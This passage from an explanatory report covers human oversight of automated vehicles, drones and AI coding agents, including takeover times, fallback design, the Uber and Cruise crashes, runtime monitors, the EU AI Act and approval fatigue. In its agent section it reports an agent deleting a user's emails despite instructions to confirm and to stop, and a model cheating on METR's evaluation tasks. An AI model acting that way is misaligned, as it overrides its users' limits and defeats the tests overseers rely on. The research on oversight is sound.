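Staff could also answer many requests at once, for example by telling every vehicle in a district that the traffic signals have lost power. That would answer hundreds of questions in seconds, but a mistake would affect every vehicle in the district. It is worth having a second person confirm such an answer, and the answer should expire when the power returns.

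### Testing a surge and a wrong answer

A surge test needs the real staff and their real tools, with simulated vehicles sending the requests. Testers can raise the request rate in steps until it is well past what the staff can handle, recording the longest waits, the number of vehicles blocking a lane and the share of wrong answers at each step. They should also cut the links to some vehicles during the surge, as a power cut might, and they need to time how quickly managers pause the service. In the queue example, half the fleet stops in under four minutes, so a manager who spends ten minutes confirming the problem is too late. The software would have to stop sending out vehicles automatically when the queue passes a set length.

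To test how a vehicle handles a wrong answer, testers can replace the agent's reply with its opposite, in simulation or on a closed track, and count how often the vehicle acts on it. The vehicle passes if it stays put or asks a second person. The school-bus question is an obvious first test.

Testers can measure staff errors by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into ordinary work, with no live vehicle acting on the replies. Dangerous scenes should be about as rare as they are on the road, since people miss more of what they seldom see. The recordings should also come from cases in which the vehicle's software had low confidence, because staff mostly receive scenes the software could not handle. An error rate measured on clear daylight pictures of school buses would be too low.

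## Taking control back, stopping, and falling back safely

A stopped automated taxi can usually wait a few more seconds for an operator's answer without much harm. There is less room for delay when an automated car is reaching its limits on a motorway, because the car keeps moving while the driver gets ready to take over. If the driver never does, the car needs something safe to do by itself.

### The steps of a takeover

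A takeover begins when the machine detects that it is approaching a situation it can't handle, such as a stretch of road without lane markings. It alerts the driver, who has to notice the alert, look at the road, understand the situation, decide whether to brake or steer, and move their hands and feet to the controls. After first moving the wheel or pedal, the driver still has to bring the car under stable control, which may mean correcting a swerve or finding a gap in the next lane.

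Researchers usually time only the middle of the takeover sequence. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies that measured the time from an alert, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. This measurement starts after the machine has detected the problem and ends before the driver has the car under control.

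The studies involved 4,556 people and yielded 520 average takeover times. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because each one is an average over a group of drivers, the standard deviation understates how much individuals differ.

Urgency explains much of the range in takeover times. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers who were given a 60-second countdown before they had to take over took 19.8 seconds. When drivers have time, they check their mirrors and settle into position, so a long takeover time is not necessarily bad.

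The comparisons within single studies are the best evidence about causes, because the experimenters changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available, compared with short | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
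| Second takeover, compared with first | 1.00 second faster |
| Takeover request, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound alert, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The last result comes from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. A driver who gets a takeover request once a month probably responds more like someone on a first trial than on a second.

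Only five of the studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may respond more slowly than they would on a road. But the averages leave out people who did not respond, which makes drivers look faster than they are.

### Fitting the slow drivers

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines non-emergency handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 to 800 metres in that time. Drivers with a second task took longer, and their times varied more.

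The slowest driver's time of 25.7 seconds is a realistic guide to how long some people will take when a car makes a non-urgent handover request before an exit, though that driver might well have responded faster in an emergency. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers wanted designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average.

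A system that allows only the median time will hand over too late for half its drivers. The earlier calculation for the mine hunter's ascent shows how quickly this risk falls as the allowed time increases. But even if a generous allowance lets drivers respond in time to 99% of takeover requests, a fleet that makes 100,000 requests a day will still have 1,000 that drivers don't answer in time. A few of those drivers may be asleep or ill, and more time would not help them. The car therefore has to allow enough time for slow drivers and have a fallback for drivers who never respond.

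Zhang and colleagues warn that they cannot determine how much time drivers need to take over safely, because crashes come from the extreme cases and they had only average takeover times. They found that conditions with slower averages also had more widely spread times, with a correlation of 0.82, so a handheld phone may delay the slowest drivers by much more than the average of 1.33 seconds.

### A fast response can be a bad one

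Drivers who have little time tend to act sooner and less well. Several of the pooled studies found that people braked or steered quickly but dangerously when they had short warnings or a heavy mental workload. Takeover time alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, since a driver could grab the wheel after one second and swerve into an occupied lane.

Earlier reviews disagreed about how much time a driver needs to take back control. One considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another judged 10 seconds adequate, with the caveat that the driver's state and the traffic also matter. Both figures are for a successful takeover, which takes much longer than first touching a control.

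A takeover test should therefore continue until the car is stable. Testers can record how close the car came to a collision, how hard the driver braked and steered, whether the driver checked the mirrors, and how long the car took to settle in its lane. Rewarding designers only for a faster first response may lead them to create alerts that startle drivers into acting before they understand what is wrong.

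Designers can help by making the handover gradual. If the automation switches off at the first touch of the wheel, a driver who leans on it by accident takes over the car without knowing it. The system could instead keep the car in its lane until the driver is steering steadily, as long as a deliberate input can still override it at once. Better sensors also help, because detecting a blocked lane from 300 metres away instead of 100 gives the driver more time, whatever the alert sounds like.

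### What UN rules require when a driver does not respond

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed on motorway-type roads and the driver may stop watching. The regulation originally limited the function to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, and keeps driving. It must intensify the alert within 4 seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. The manoeuvre normally cannot start until 10 seconds after the demand began, but a severe failure allows it to start immediately. The car should not normally brake harder than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre. The driver can take over at any point,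 even while the car is stopping.

The 10 seconds are the minimum wait before the car stops itself, not a time in which every driver is expected to respond. The slowest participants in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken over after the car had started braking. During the wait, the automation has to keep driving competently even though it has already requested a takeover. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 metres while braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres and then 163 metres, more than half a kilometre in total.

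The regulation also requires the system to confirm, before the driver is needed, that they are in the seat, wearing a belt and available, using signs such as eye or head movements. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver and then issues a transition demand. If a collision is imminent, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted broader rules, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum passed the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement, lets manufacturers sell a vehicle approved in one participating country in the others. A matching technical regulation, under a 1998 agreement, covers countries such as the United States and China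 but does not require them to recognise each other's approvals.

The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to minutes in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A manufacturer can therefore justify a takeover time that suits its own system, but assessors need to examine the evidence closely because there may be no fixed limit for that time.

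According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a company that sells vehicle security software, the rules separate functions that need a "fallback user", a person who must resume control on request, from functions that need nobody. The system must verify that a fallback user is ready before transferring control. If the user is absent or doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition". In one of the regulation's tables, a draft amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with a phrase about falling back to that condition. This change of emphasis is useful because a car can complete a manoeuvre correctly and still end up somewhere dangerous.

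Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month after adoption, whereas a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The later date fits the usual waiting period for regulations under the 1958 agreement. A manufacturer would be unwise to assume that Regulation 185 is already in force before confirming the date for its own market.

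### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

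| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 44 mph | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay still |
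| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | 43 mph | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

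The car detected something 5.6 seconds before it hit the pedestrian, but each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, more than four seconds passed before the system detected the emergency.

The system then suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, so the design relied on her to notice the hazard herself, at night, and act in time.

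After the delay, the system would brake firmly only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car was to sound an alert and slow gently, which wasted the chance to make the crash less severe. The car had about 22 metres left when the software predicted the collision. By simple arithmetic, immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. The actual impact speed would have been higher than 18 mph, because brakes take time to build up force and the system limited how abruptly it could apply them.

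Earlier on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that it was handing back control, and the operator took over three seconds later. She could take over promptly when the car requested it, but the alert before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to take over.

Uber required its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. This operator looked towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one glance of 26.5 seconds on the same street during the previous lap. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The research on monitoring shows that people stop looking during long periods without trouble.

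The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction during that part of the trip. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, and called this kind of distraction a typical effect of automation. The operator neglected her job, and Uber had made that job the main protection against a foreseeable software failure after reducing the crew from two people to one.

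A second person or a camera that detects long glances away from the road might have restored the operator's attention, but neither would have removed the one-second delay. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can't prevent a collision.

### When a stop is safe

Stopping is a safe fallback only if the stopped state is less dangerous than carrying on and the system can reach that state and stay in it. For example, an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a robot arm that loses power may drop its load.

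| Fallback | Where it works | Where it may do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops in its lane | Slow, quiet street | Fast motorway, railway crossing |
| Car pulls over | Clear kerb, working steering and sensors | Somebody under or beside the car |
| Drone returns to its launch point | Clear route, enough battery | Launch ship has moved, another aircraft is on the route |
| Drone lands immediately | Empty field | Crowd, open water |
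| Mine hunter surfaces | Open water near its support ship | Shipping lane |
| Mine hunter settles on the seabed | Firm, flat bottom | Strong current, or a leak that needs quick recovery |

No single fallback works everywhere, so the system needs a rule for choosing among them. That rule depends on sensors and software that may have caused the problem. A car with broken steering cannot pull over, and one that has lost its cameras cannot detect whether the kerb is clear. Designers can rank the fallbacks by how much working equipment each one needs, ending with one that needs very little.

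On a drone, an operator's "stop" command could mean hover, land or cut the motors. If the console has only one red button, the crew must know which of these it does and have separate controls for any of the others they need. Testers should press the button in every phase of a mission, including during a fallback, because interrupting a half-finished landing may leave the drone worse off than letting it continue.

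### The Cruise crash

A fallback can itself injure someone, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

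Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the vehicle's data. In findings published in January 2024, they attributed the second movement to a classification error. The software had treated the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to clear the road after a minor side impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of collision had occurred and stopped to investigate before driving on.

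Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, since a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But after a car hits a person, pulling over is wrong unless somebody knows where that person is. The car started this fallback automatically, not because a human failed to respond, so a remote assistant would have had to understand the scene and intervene almost at once to prevent it.

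California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would stay still after certain collisions. A stopped car may obstruct the emergency services until someone moves it, but the stop also creates a useful touchpoint, because a person can look at the scene through the cameras, speak to people nearby and decide whether the car may move. Waymo's remote agent in Santa Monica called 911 before directing the car to the curb, which was a safer order.

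A fallback test should therefore include cases in which the system misidentifies why a fallback is needed. For a taxi, testers could place a dummy under the car, feed the software the sensor pattern of a light side impact, and check that the taxi stays where it is. A test that checked only whether the taxi can pull over smoothly would pass the behaviour that injured the pedestrian.

### When the link is lost

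Remote systems commonly detect a lost link with a heartbeat, a short signal sent at regular intervals. If the vehicle receives no heartbeat for a set time, it starts its fallback.

A longer wait before the fallback means fewer unnecessary returns to base but a slower response to a genuine loss of link. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and loses its link ten times an hour, for two seconds on average. If the lengths of the gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare, about 8% last more than five seconds and 0.7% last more than ten. A five-second limit would trigger the fallback roughly every hour and a quarter. A ten-second limit would trigger it about once every 15 hours, but the drone would fly another 100 metres before reacting to a genuine loss. The better choice depends on whether the extra 100 metres of unsupervised flight is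 more dangerous than an unnecessary return to base.

A link can also fail in one direction. The operator may still receive live video after the drone has stopped receiving commands, and wrongly believe they still have control. The console should show when the drone last acknowledged a command, as well as when the latest video frame arrived.

The system also needs a rule for when the link returns. If the operator pressed "turn left" three times while the link was down, the drone should not carry out all three turns when it reconnects, so commands need an expiry time. The operator also needs to know whether the drone will continue its fallback or resume the mission. Making the drone wait for a new instruction is usually safer, provided it can wait safely.

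The fallback for a lost control link can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its software should have turned it back to its airfield, but it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

Testers can find such faults only by cutting the link to a real or faithfully simulated vehicle. They should cut it at awkward moments, such as halfway through a turn, during a software restart, or while an earlier fallback is running. For military systems, they also have to consider an enemy who jams the link, knows the vehicle will fly straight home, and waits along the route.

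### Replacing the human check with a monitor

When operators have too little time to intervene, or no link to the system, designers can have another machine intervene instead. In runtime assurance, a complex controller runs the system in normal conditions while a simpler monitor checks whether the system is about to cross a safety limit. If so, the monitor transfers control to a backup, which performs a simple action such as stopping or turning back. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version of this design in 2001. The design is appealing because engineers can test the monitor and the backup thoroughly even if the main controller is too complex to verify.

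The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps because high acceleration has made them unconscious, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with ordinary flying. The Air Force has credited it with saving several pilots since it entered service in 2014.

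The Volvo in the Tempe crash came with collision warning and automatic braking that could have played a similar role, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB reports that the companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the results may be optimistic, but they suggest that an independent monitor could have compensated for both the software's errors and the operator's inattention. Uber made the Volvo systems available again after the crash.

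A monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches its limit, early enough to allow for the monitor's own delays. The mine hunter may leave its channel by up to 200 metres. Suppose it moves at 2 metres per second, the monitor checks its position every 5 seconds, and turning back takes 15 metres. The vehicle can travel 10 metres between checks, and its position estimate may be wrong by 40 metres. The monitor therefore needs a 65-metre margin, so it must turn the vehicle back when its estimated position is 135 metres outside the channel. If an update lets the vehicle travel at 4 metres per second, that margin is too small, even though nobody has changed the monitor.

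Like any second check, the monitor also needs its own source of data. If a current has carried the mine hunter 300 metres off course without the navigation software detecting it, the monitor could find the error only by using a separate source, such as an acoustic position fix from the support ship.

False interventions can make a monitor dangerous or unbearable. If it checks once a second for ten hours and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false trigger, about 30% of missions will end early. (The share would be lower in practice because real errors tend to cluster.) Uber suppressed braking to avoid false alarms, which also removed much of the protection. It would be better to require two sensors to agree, or to start with a mild response such as slowing down, as long as that leaves time for a stronger one.

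A programme has to test the monitor and the backup separately from the main controller. Testers can steer the system towards its limits from many speeds and positions to check that the monitor acts in time. They can also give the monitor false sensor readings, and start the backup from the worst state it might have to take over from. They should check what happens after the monitor intervenes, because an operator who doesn't know that it has may counteract it or restart a mission that it stopped for a good reason. Ordinary missions provide little of this evidence. If the main controller approaches a limit once in 1,000 missions, a programme could complete hundreds without the monitor having to intervene.

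Replacing a person with a monitor also changes the function allocation, because the monitor's designers now decide in advance which limits matter, and they will miss some. For example, a human supervisor may notice that a mine hunter is inside its permitted area but heading for a group of divers, while a monitor that checks only the area will let it continue.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

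Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include certain systems used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits and monitor its operation to detect unexpected performance. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to interpret that output correctly and be free to ignore, override or reverse it. They must also be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight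 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14's reference to a safe state rules out a stop button that merely cuts the power when that would be dangerous. But the article sets no response time, so a working button alone does not show that an overseer could press it soon enough. To show that oversight is effective, the provider would need to measure how long it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the system, and provide evidence that the resulting state is safe.

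Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by face recognition. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with the mine hunter's search area, the second check is much more useful if the second person hasn't seen the first person's answer.

The high-risk requirements were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

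Many of the vehicles discussed here fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a navy's mine hunter. It leaves cars and civil aircraft to their own approval laws, although the European Commission must take requirements such as human oversight into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A robotaxi company would therefore look first to vehicle regulations for its duties on takeovers and stops. Article 14 would apply directly to a company selling software to screen job applicants.

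## Instructing, approving and interrupting AI software agents

An AI software agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most of the evidence about supervising these agents comes from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. It can delete a folder in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it.

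The table lists a coding agent's touchpoints in the same way as those of the mine hunter.

| Touchpoint | What the person sees | If nobody acts | How a bad or late input does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and permissions at the start | Their own description of the task, and a settings file | Agent does not start | Agent can reach a live database it does not need |
| Approval prompt | The command the agent wants to run | Agent waits | Person approves a destructive command |
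| Agent's question | A choice of approaches, or a request for missing facts | Agent waits | Person confirms a mistaken assumption |
| Interruption | A scrolling record of the agent's work | Agent carries on | Person stops it after the damage |
| Review of the result | The changed code and the agent's summary | Code waits, or goes live if the team allows it | Person accepts code that looks right but is faulty |

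An agent waits for an answer to an approval prompt, so the person has unlimited time but still has to pay attention. Interrupting the agent requires both attention and speed. Reviewing the finished code can't make up for a careless approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or the agent can read a secret file, without leaving any trace in the code.

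An instruction is also much weaker than a permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. If her email account had blocked the agent from deleting anything, the messages would have been safe however the agent interpreted her instruction.

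### How long agents run and how often people step in

The most detailed field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's products.

| Measure in Claude Code | Result | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | Median about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | Clock time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts |
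| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Usage records of people who signed up after 19 September 2025 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users | The same usage records |
| Agent's requests for clarification | More than twice as common on the most complex tasks as on the simplest | 500,000 sessions, which Claude sorted by complexity |

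These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's own researchers couldn't read them either, so they relied on Claude to classify the sessions.

Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, and they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. The figures also don't show how any one person changes, because people who reach 750 sessions differ from those who give up after ten.

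The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of 203 developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruptions therefore show that people keep the work on course, but are weak evidence that anyone would stop a dangerous command in time.

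On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches about a third of the time. Such questions are useful, but an agent, like a robotaxi, does not ask about mistakes it has not noticed.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People therefore appear to be least involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

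### How much work can pass between check-ins

Clock time understates how much an agent does, because agents usually work faster than people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone.

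METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at nearly five hours. It estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

Suppose an agent works for two hours, without human input, on a task that would take a person 16 hours. The developer then has two working days' worth of changes to review, and if the task is at the agent's 50% time horizon, there is an even chance that the agent has failed. If checking the work takes a quarter of the time needed to do it by hand, the review takes four hours, twice as long as the agent's run. A developer who allows only 20 minutes will have to accept most of the changes unchecked.

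The estimates depend heavily on METR's methods. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR called none of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

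METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks its models can handle has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

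A time horizon is therefore a rough guide to how much well-specified coding an agent might finish unsupervised. A team planning its own check-ins would learn more by recording how many commands its agents run and how many files they change between human inputs.

### Why approval becomes a habit

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files, unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

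Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%.

For an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

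The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so developers may do better on real projects. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who rushed may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The incentives make this habit easy to acquire. Suppose a developer receives 200 prompts a day, each takes ten seconds to read properly, and one in 2,000 is dangerous. Reading them all takes 33 minutes a day and catches one dangerous command about every ten working days. Skimming saves half an hour, usually with no ill effect, so the developer learns that "approve" is the right answer. People also miss rare problems more often than common ones, as they do in other monitoring work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is plenty of time for the habit to form.

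The person approving an agent's steps also wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that needing to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

Even an attentive person may be unable to judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script, for example, may give the script's name but not its contents.

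Developers who review code carefully or know about the dangers of agents don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and grow more casual.

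These habits are self-reported, and people may have described them too favorably. Nearly half of the practitioners who answered this question for Salerno and colleagues said they read permission requests carefully. Anthropic's testers were different people doing different work, but their results suggest that such claims need testing.

### What the alternatives give up

One remedy is to ask only about consequential actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that the safest policy does not ask about every action. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer who sees every command catches 10% of the dangerous ones, while one who sees only a selected few catches 60% of the dangerous ones shown. Selection then catches more as long as the filter picks out more than a sixth of all dangerous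 commands. However, any dangerous command the filter misses runs without review.

Irreversible actions are the obvious ones to require approval for. Only 0.8% of the customers' actions in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible, so asking about those alone would eliminate more than 99% of the prompts that asking about every action would produce. But "irreversible" has to include disclosing confidential information, because restoring a backup does not make a leaked password secret again.

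Limiting an agent's permissions in advance works even when nobody is paying attention. A team can confine the agent to one folder, give it a copy of the database, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach other systems. This is less convenient, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and an agent without access to the live system can't repair it.

People may also avoid setting firm limits. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved or blocked each action individually. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decisions the rules were meant to settle. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that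 went beyond the task, compared with about 60% in the first group.

This result also complicates the case for fewer prompts. The people who set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved a larger share of the excessive actions they saw. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan did not test that explanation. Some may have wanted the extra help, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The money was imaginary, and Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomisation. Still, a programme shouldn't assume that people who see fewer prompts will check each one more carefully.

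Automatic screening replaces the person with another model, which checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. It blocked 937 (89%) of the commands given to the 1,053 testers.

The automatic screen missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If human and automatic errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the screen misses therefore seem to be hard for people to catch too, so adding routine human approval after it would achieve little. A second safeguard should work differently, for example by removing the permission.

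Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic benefits commercially when agents run for longer, so an outside replication would be valuable.

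Screening does not draw on a person's understanding of the situation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the screen may allow a risky action if the user's intention is ambiguous or the screen has too little information about the surroundings, and that it may block harmless actions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that users review the actions themselves. Screening also encourages longer runs, though by the experiment's figures, an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands as under manual approval for the same number to get through.

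Finally, a person can approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They probably reject some plans because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger, but the rejections show that people engage with plans. A plan describes the purpose of the work, which a developer can judge better than a string of commands.

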